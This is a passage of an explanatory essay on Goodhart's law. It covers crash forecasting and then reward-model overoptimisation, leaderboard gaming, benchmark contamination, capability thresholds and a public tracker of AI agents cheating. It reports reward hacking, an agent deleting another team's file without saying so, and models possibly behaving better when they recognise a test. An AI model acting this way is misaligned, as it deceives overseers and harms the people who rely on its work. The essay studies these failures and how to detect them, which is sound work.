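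They also looked for signs that distinguish run-ups that end in a crash. Before the American crashes, prices had become more volatile, the rise had sped up, and newer companies had gained more than older ones. More companies had also issued new shares, 34% compared with 22% in the run-ups that did not crash. Heavy trading, which people often associate with bubbles, was just as common in both groups. Several of these signs also predicted low returns, which challenges Fama more directly than the crash rates do. With 11 signs and only 40 cases, some would seem to predict returns by chance, but at least five still did so after a correction for this.

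A bigger problem is that the 40 cases overlap. Four industries met the test between March 1928 and July 1929 and then crashed together, and four of the crashes around 2000 were in branches of technology. The 21 crashes fall into only about eight periods. Excluding the five crashes from 1999 and 2000 leaves 35 run-ups, of which 16 crashed (46%). Excluding the four from 1928 and 1929 as well leaves 31, of which 12 crashed (39%). That is still well above 14%, so the result does not depend on the two most famous crashes. The exact probabilities are uncertain, though, especially the 80%, which comes from 15 cases.

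In their statistical tests, Greenwood and colleagues allowed for the overlap by treating cases from the same year as related. The 107 cases from other countries are weaker evidence than 107 independent cases would be, because many belong to the same worldwide booms in technology and commodities.

### What happens to a forecast after publication

Crashes are too rare to show directly what happens when traders read a forecast, but economists have published many smaller forecasts about which shares will do better than others. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff followed 97 of these forecasts from 80 studies. For most, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares forecast to do best and selling short the fifth forecast to do worst.

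McLean and Pontiff compared average returns in three periods. The average was 0.58% a month in the years that the original studies covered, 26% below that level between the end of those years and publication, and 58% below it after publication. A pattern that was only a fluke should disappear as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has published it. If traders learn about a pattern from the published paper, the return should fall again after publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore attributed the difference, 32 percentage points, to publication. They considered this a minimum, because some traders may have read the research before publication and caused part of the earlier fall.

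Other evidence also suggested that traders were reducing the returns. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares predicted to do badly. Returns fell less where trading was costly or risky. More recent figures are lower still. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that the median pattern earned about 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% afterwards, and only about 0.07% among larger companies.

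Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on the idea that publishing a return pattern weakens it. They calculated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory behind them, and selected those that would have predicted returns in the years a published study covered. After those years, the published patterns kept 53% of their original return and the selected ratios kept 51%. Most of these ratios had probably never appeared in a journal, so publication is unlikely to have directly caused their decline.

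Luck is one possible cause, since both methods select patterns that looked good in past data. But *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) points out that a decline caused by luck should be complete within months of the end of the original data. Instead, returns were down by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten. The paper estimates that 38 of those 50 points were a real fall in the return investors could expect.

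Traders may have become better at finding patterns of every kind, whether or not journals had published them. When Chen and colleagues picked the ratios that had worked best up to 1980, returns did not fall on average between 1981 and 2004, but then dropped to about 40% of their original level. This looks more like a change in the whole market than a response to one paper after another. Economists have suggested both the spread of the internet and academic research as causes. A market-wide change is hard to separate from the effect of publication, because the computer often found the same themes as the researchers, such as heavy investment or new share issues, and traders who acted on a published pattern would have eroded similar unpublished ones too.

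*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) confirmed the drop after publication in 72 patterns. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a pattern explained little of the difference in how much the patterns faded. The year of publication explained 30% of it, with newer patterns fading more. Traders may now react faster, or later researchers may have searched harder and found more flukes.

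Traders have probably competed away much of these returns, though publication itself may have contributed less than McLean and Pontiff estimated. On average, about half of the original return survived for years, even though traders could bet on the patterns every month and spread the risk over hundreds of shares, neither of which they can do with a crash. But a trusted forecast of a 40% fall would offer far more than half a percent a month, so traders would have a much stronger reason to act on it. The evidence therefore supports the efficient-markets argument that competition tends to reduce predictable returns, but not the claim that it always eliminates them.

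### Sealed forecasts

Public forecasts of crashes are hard to score because traders may react to them and forecasters tend to remind people only of their successes. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to avoid both problems in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009). They wrote down three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth in December. They kept the documents secret until 3 May 2010 but published a hash of each one beforehand.

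A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string, and the string does not reveal the file's contents. When the group published the documents, anyone could recalculate the hashes and confirm that nobody had altered the forecasts in the meantime. The group also promised to report every case, including the failures. Without that promise, a forecaster could hash ten contradictory predictions and later publish only the one that came true.

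Secrecy also kept the market from reacting. A sealed forecast tests what Grunberg and Modigliani called private prediction, but does not show whether the same forecast would have stayed accurate if published. The experiment separated recognising a bubble before it ends from predicting, with better than chance accuracy, when it will end, which people often confuse. The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) covers seven further bubbles but gives likely end dates for only four of them.

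Four forecasts are too few to settle either claim. Suppose a volatile asset that has been rising fast has a 40% chance of a marked downturn in any six months. Someone who forecast a downturn for four such assets would be right about at least three of them 18% of the time by luck. Six successes out of seven would be much better evidence, since luck would produce a result that good only about 2% of the time. But these percentages hold only if the assets move independently, and markets often turn together, as Greenwood and colleagues' cases show. The forecasters also have to define the end of a bubble in advance, because a slow slide or a pause could otherwise count as a success.

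### Warnings about AI companies

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. The same week Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. Three weeks later the chipmaker Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. In January 2026 the Fund listed a reassessment of expectations about AI among the main risks to the world economy.

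Nvidia's rise does not show that the warnings were wrong or that investors ignored them. The officials gave no date or probability, so a trader who agreed with them still would not have known when to sell. Much of what they said about prices was already public. In December 1996 the economist Robert Shiller warned that American share prices were high, and they then doubled before they fell. A trader who sold short on his warning would have faced heavy losses.

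Undated warnings like these are also hard to prove wrong. Greenwood and colleagues chose a two-year limit partly so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim success when prices crashed in 2000. By that standard, a crash would have to come by October 2027 to count as a success for the warnings of October 2025. Whether or not one comes, a single outcome could not show whether the officials had judged the risk correctly.

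## From 2018: Goodhart's law in machine learning

Goodhart stated his law in one sentence without mathematics, and it stayed that way for about forty years. Machine learning gave researchers a reason to make it exact. A training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model in whatever direction raises a score. The bankers who got round the corset had to think of each new method themselves, alongside their other work. A training program can make many thousands of adjustments guided only by the score, so it may exploit gaps between the score and the designers' purpose that no institution would have found. Researchers can also repeat training under controlled conditions, which nobody could do with the British money supply.

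### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal when someone optimizes for the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. An employer who hires the applicant with the best test score probably gets someone who is able but was also lucky on the test, so the new employee's work will tend to be less impressive than the score.

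In extremal Goodhart, the link between a measure and its target changes at extreme values. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary winds may read too low in a storm stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage as they usually do.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a proxy changes its link to the goal. A company that wants to generate electricity may choose a site for its high past wind speeds, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

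Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Only the adversarial variant requires another agent who reacts, as British banks did when they moved business out of £M3 to avoid the corset. The other three can occur when a regulator or a training program acts alone. For instance, a central bank encounters the regressional variant when it picks a monetary aggregate whose steady record was partly luck. The variants also need different remedies, since hiding a test from people who might cheat does not reduce noise.

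### What a high score is worth

Suppose a program scores many possible answers to a question, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. In general,

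expected quality = score × (variance of quality)/(variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error had a variance of 3, an answer that scored 3 would have an expected quality of only 0.75.

Choosing the highest score is still worthwhile. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average quality of about 2.3, and the best-scoring of a million about 3.4. Choosing directly by quality would give 3.2 and 4.9. Noise of this kind therefore reduces the gain from selection, but more selection never makes the result worse.

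That changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows, as it does for financial returns. Suppose half of all answers are worth 0 and half are worth 3, and the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1.

| Score an answer must exceed | Chance for a worthless answer | Chance for a good answer | Share of accepted answers that are good |
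|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Certain | Certain | 50% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | Certain | 94% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 49 | 67% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,409 | 52% |

A moderate minimum score works very well, but an extreme one is hardly better than choosing at random. Almost any score above 100 comes from a huge error, and a good answer's three extra points barely improve its chance of scoring that high. If the errors were normal with variance 1, more than 99.9% of the answers scoring above 4 would be good, and that share would keep rising as the minimum increased.

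Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted items falls back to the average of all items as the required score rises without limit. If independent errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted items also rises without limit.

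A high correlation between score and quality is therefore weak evidence that the score is safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is high enough for selecting the top 14% of items, but selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. For normally distributed errors, their formula implies that a score with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the selected share falls to about one item in 50 billion.

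They also simulated a system that recommends videos or articles to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown, a feedback loop studied in performative prediction. The test used to choose the system underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 possible settings, test results and true results had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test result had a true result of 986, while the best available true result was 56,539.

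### Reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models often train a reward model to score answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, which turns the score from a proxy for quality into a target.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an accident at OpenAI in which Paul Christiano's team trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, so the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding.

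Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while those from the large one rose and then fell.

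They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To compare a model with its starting point they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence and R is the gain in true quality, the fitted curves were

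best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α determines the early gain and β how fast the losses build up. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it still worked with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

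Independent normal errors can't explain why quality fell, because under the formula for such errors, quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to favour length, and further optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed errors, which would be another explanation. They used open reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and most of the resulting distributions looked roughly normal. They suspect that errors depend on quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates most are often bad.

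One of their examples shows why it matters whether errors depend on quality. Quality again has a variance of 1. A grader makes no mistakes on very good or very bad answers, but on middling ones, with a quality between −1 and 1, the errors have a variance of 4. About one middling answer in 1.6 million will score above 10, but only about one answer in 10²³ has a quality above 10. Virtually every answer with a score above 10 is therefore middling, even though the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality.

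### What later experiments found

Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall with different kinds of score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the score comes from a written checklist. On medical questions, true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

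Quality doesn't always rise first, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that early in training, a legal model's accuracy fell from 50% after 15 steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while its proxy score rose. In a later test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only 4. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

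Quality may also level off without falling, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found with three families of models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy had no matching gain in quality. The type of failure depended on what the reward model rewarded. Language models trained with a reward model that rewarded confident details invented facts about non-existent things in at least 97% of tests. Those trained with another, which rewarded signs of diligence, avoided answering between 67% and 98% of factual questions.

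The 2022 curve is common but not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that, like best-of-n, leave the model unchanged. Depending on conditions, true quality could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

The main addition to the 2022 result concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in quality can't exceed

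σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Moving further from the starting model therefore raises the limit only until K reaches roughly log(pM). Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

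They tested this with a judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew almost exactly in line with the square root of log M, so adding data helps only slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by less than 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

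Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that spreading the same distance d over k rounds would add βd log k to true quality, if α and β stayed the same. Going from eight rounds to sixteen would then help only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows the damage but helps less each time.

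### Goodhart's own model of manipulation

Reward models can fail even when nobody tries to game them. Almost fifty years after his original remark, Goodhart returned to the case where people do try, in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper considers a statistician who fits a prediction formula to past data that nobody had manipulated, then publishes the formula. People then alter their own data, at some cost, to get a more favorable prediction.

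Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points to an applicant's credit score for every £1,000 in savings. Applicants can borrow from relatives to raise their balance for a day. Borrowing £1,000a adds 2a points but takes trouble that applicants value at a²/2 points, so the best choice is a = 2. Everyone borrows £2,000 and gains 4 points, for trouble equivalent to 2 points. If the formula instead adds β points per £1,000 and the trouble is equivalent to ca²/2 points, the score rises by β²/c.

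The lender can correct this by subtracting 4 points from every applicant's score, which makes the predictions as accurate as they were with honest data. But every applicant still goes to the trouble of borrowing from relatives, and gains nothing by it, because an honest applicant would look 4 points worse than she is.

If the cost depends on the percentage change in the balance, people with larger savings add more, and the lender has to lower the coefficient instead. For instance, if everyone doubles the balance they show when the coefficient is 1, the predictions are the same as with a coefficient of 2 and true balances.

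In both cases the statistician works out how people would respond to each possible formula and chooses the one that predicts best after they have responded. Lucas asked for this kind of calculation, and its result is a fixed point.

Statisticians often penalise large coefficients to stop a formula from fitting chance patterns in the data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that this also discourages manipulation. In the example, reducing the coefficient from 2 to 1 cuts the false gain from 4 points to 1. But a statistician who cares only about accuracy will set the penalty too low, because the applicants bear the cost of manipulation. Averaging two formulas that rely on different inputs can halve that cost.

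The correction works only if the lender knows the costs and they are similar for all applicants. If some applicants have no relatives to borrow from, subtracting 4 points makes them look worse than they are. A high balance may then depend more on an applicant's family than on her thrift.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

An error that leaves the ranking of options unchanged does no harm. If a reward model overrates every answer by 5 points, the answer with the highest score is still the best. Few proxies preserve the ranking across everything a system might do. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Joar Skalse and others showed in 2022 that a non-trivial proxy is completely safe from exploitation only if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true goal.

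Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. A proxy fails the test if the system that scores highest on it does worse on the true measure than the system the developers started with. In the best-of-n example, this test would allow choosing among up to 24 million answers, although 150 is the best number.

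Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe a case in which a proxy stops being informative but remains safe. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the score is almost useless for judging which of the very highest scorers is better, yet their quality keeps rising as the required score rises. They prove that this holds even if quality and error are correlated, as long as quality varies more than error. In another of their examples, the error has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to occur where quality is lowest, so selecting for a high score drives quality down to its minimum.

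Developers commonly penalise a language model during training for diverging far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had about the same effect on quality as stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty guarantees nothing if the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose one in a trillion of the original model's answers gets a score of a million purely by error. A new model that gives such answers one time in a thousand will score 1,000 higher on average, even though its other answers are no better. The divergence between the two models is only about 0.02, so the penalty would be tiny.

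Other safeguards avoid relying on a single fixed proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training a system to do well on every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true goal. Wang and colleagues tested audits that penalized a model for reward it had not earned. For the same average penalty, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, and checking answers at random was as efficient as targeting particular answers.

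Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained model always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, that these differences are harmless only under narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will make them harmful. They think serious harm is plausibly the default result of strong optimisation, and conclude that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

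They are right that good results so far can't prove that a proxy will survive harder optimisation. Aouad and colleagues could see where quality peaked only because they had a judge whose scores they treated as the truth, which developers outside such experiments lack. But a lack of proof that a proxy is safe is not evidence that it will fail, and in the experiments true quality sometimes fell and sometimes only levelled off. Developers can also ask people who had no part in the training to rate a sample of answers, and stop optimising when the ratings drop. This would not help if the first failure were irreversible, the case that worries Maier and colleagues most.

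The mathematics supports the version of Goodhart's law that includes the words "tend to", because the same amount of optimisation can improve or ruin quality, depending on how the errors are distributed and whether they are correlated with low quality.

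## From 2023: how AI developers respond to evaluation results

Developers respond to scores more slowly than a training program does, through their choices of which model to release, what to train it on and which results to report. One score they follow closely comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

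### The best of 27

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants of a model on the site under disguised names, then published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because the site seemed to show Cohere's model to visitors less often than rivals' models.

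Testing many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. A score depends partly on who happened to vote and what they asked, so it differs from the model's true level by a random amount, whose typical size is the standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single score has about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high. With 27 independent scores, the chance that at least one is that high is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 is 2.0 standard errors above the true level.

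Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice to see how much scores vary by chance. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% ranges. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, calculated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5.

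| Equally good variants tested | Average luck in the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 11 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

A simulation by Singh and colleagues gave much larger effects. One passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Arena and a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, object that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The objection is fair, but real variants do differ. If their true levels vary as much as the errors in their scores, with a standard deviation of 11 points for each, the best-scoring of 27 variants will score about 31 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be luck.

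Arena welcomes the real half, because private testing helps developers find their best model. It says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. The margins of error of the two identical copies do overlap, as Arena points out, but a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher score still gains four places.

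Arena's better argument is that the luck fades as new visitors vote. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. But if the score still includes 2,000 votes from before the developer chose which variant to release, half of the luck remains at that point. Counting only the votes cast after the choice would remove all of it.

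New votes don't help if the public gets a different model from the one on the leaderboard. In April 2025 a chat model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" briefly ranked second. According to *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026), Meta released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's organisers said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and revised the rules. The votes may have measured the experimental version accurately, but they were a poor guide to the public one.

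### Training on the test

Developers also get data from the leaderboard. A company that runs its own model for the site can see every question visitors ask that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30%.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It helped little with other tasks. Arena replied that a language model judges the ArenaHard answers, so the gain is not evidence about human votes. Scores on ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena are 98.6% correlated, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that the correlation would hold once developers trained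 for one of them. The experiment shows that a developer can tune a model to a test without making it much better in general, but not how much this would raise its rank on the live site.

Contamination can produce a similar result by accident. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, a model must fix a bug that human programmers have already fixed, and hidden tests check the new code. The original fixes are public, so a developer that trains a model on code from the internet will probably include some of the answers.

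If a share c of the tasks has leaked, and a model solves leaked tasks with probability q and new ones with probability p, it scores p + c(q − p). A model that solves 60% of new tasks and 95% of leaked ones will score 70.5% if 30% of the tasks have leaked. A better model that had seen none of the tasks could get the same score, and testers have no dependable way to tell the two apart. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

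In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the task description. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

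The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled release notes that mentioned a required detail. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI also used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview with questions about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

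The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because contamination can make rival models look better. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and the examples of recalled answers are convincing whatever its motive. But they don't show that any developer deliberately trained on the answers.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The more cautious of its two reviews found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, or 72.6%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks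 have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes, so contamination need not explain all 56.

A model can also find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that the testers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

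### Capability thresholds

Some of these tests also serve as warnings. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Errors in the test can therefore distort judgements about how dangerous a model is. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less capable and could delay a warning.

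A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will take extra precautions. For example, a developer might promise stronger security for any model that can give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for "High" and "Critical" biological abilities, as well as tests for hacking and for AI that improves itself. Developers can't measure these dangers directly, so they use test results as a proxy.

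A threshold gives a developer the opposite incentive from a leaderboard. Suppose a score above 50% on a hacking test requires precautions that would cost $100 million, and a model scores 52%. Lowering the score by three points is worth up to $100 million, but the same reduction is worth nothing for a model that scores 80%. If developers respond to this incentive, an unusual number of models should score just below the threshold, as IndyMac's reported capital ratio stayed just above a threshold. Only a few leading models come out each year, so it would take a long time to establish such a pattern.

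The developer might reduce the dangerous ability itself, as the threshold's designers would want. It might lower only the score, for instance by training the model to refuse the test questions, although someone could later get around the refusals. It might also reinterpret the result, or change the rule so that the same result no longer requires the same precautions.

A developer could lower the ability itself by removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training data. If the model then scored 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%, its failure rate would have doubled, from 10% to 20%, but it would still pass most of the test.

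The two scores alone can't show how much real hacking ability the model lost. A different hacking test would help, because its score should also fall if removing the material really reduced the ability. Testers could also train a copy of the model on the missing material and see how much training it takes to restore the ability. This matters most if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because other people can then do the same.

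Reinterpretation can be justified, since OpenAI's audits found serious errors in two widely used tests. But a developer has more reason to look for errors in a result that would delay a release than in one that would allow it. Suppose a model's true level is 52%, the line is at 50%, and the test has a standard error of four points. One test will put the model above the line 69% of the time. If the developer repeats every test that comes out above the line, and accepts the warning only when the second result is also above it, the chance of accepting the warning falls to 48%. Requiring a third result above the line lowers it to 33%. Each retest may seem reasonable on its own, but together they amount to choosing the lowest score, just as a developer may choose its highest score for a leaderboard.

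Developers have also changed their rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to hold back more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. In November the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited this decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

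Under a narrower provision in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm when people can get similar help from another.

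Both companies' reasons have some merit, but they make one developer's precautions depend on what its rivals do. Each developer has more reason to relax its rules when it expects the others to relax theirs, which makes the situation more like a bank run than a traffic jam. If several developers adopted OpenAI's provision, the least careful one could lower the standard for the rest, even if each of the others stayed slightly stricter.

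Changing the rule damages the information less than a change that affects only the score. The test can still correctly show that a model is dangerous, but outsiders must now also read the current policy to infer what the developer will do.

### A public tracker of cheating

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data, run the tests on each new release and publish every result. One of the 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

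Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. These gaps are too large to be luck, but smaller ones could be luck. With a few hundred runs for each model, the difference between Astra's 0.8% and the 1.1% of its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol is only about one run.

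Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that such a model may also cheat when much more depends on its work. The cheating rate is a proxy for that risk. A developer could reduce the rate by making its models more honest in general, which would be a real improvement, or by training them on situations that resemble the 25 scenarios. The rate could also fall because a model recognises the test and behaves better only during it.

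Gray Swan measured the first models before it launched the tracker, so those scores can't reflect a reaction to the public ranking. They may reflect developers' earlier contact with its tests, because the company also works for them. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings they can use to design safeguards and train models. Using these findings can make models safer, but it also lets developers learn what the tests measure without seeing the private questions.

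The best evidence that the scores were becoming targets would come from new scenarios. Gray Swan could write a second set that measures the same kinds of cheating in unfamiliar settings, then run both sets on models from before and after the launch. If the older models cheated in 10% of runs on both sets, and the newer ones cheated in 2% on the original set and 9% on the new one, seven of the eight points of improvement would be specific to the original set. If the newer models' rate fell to 2% on both, the improvement would probably be general.

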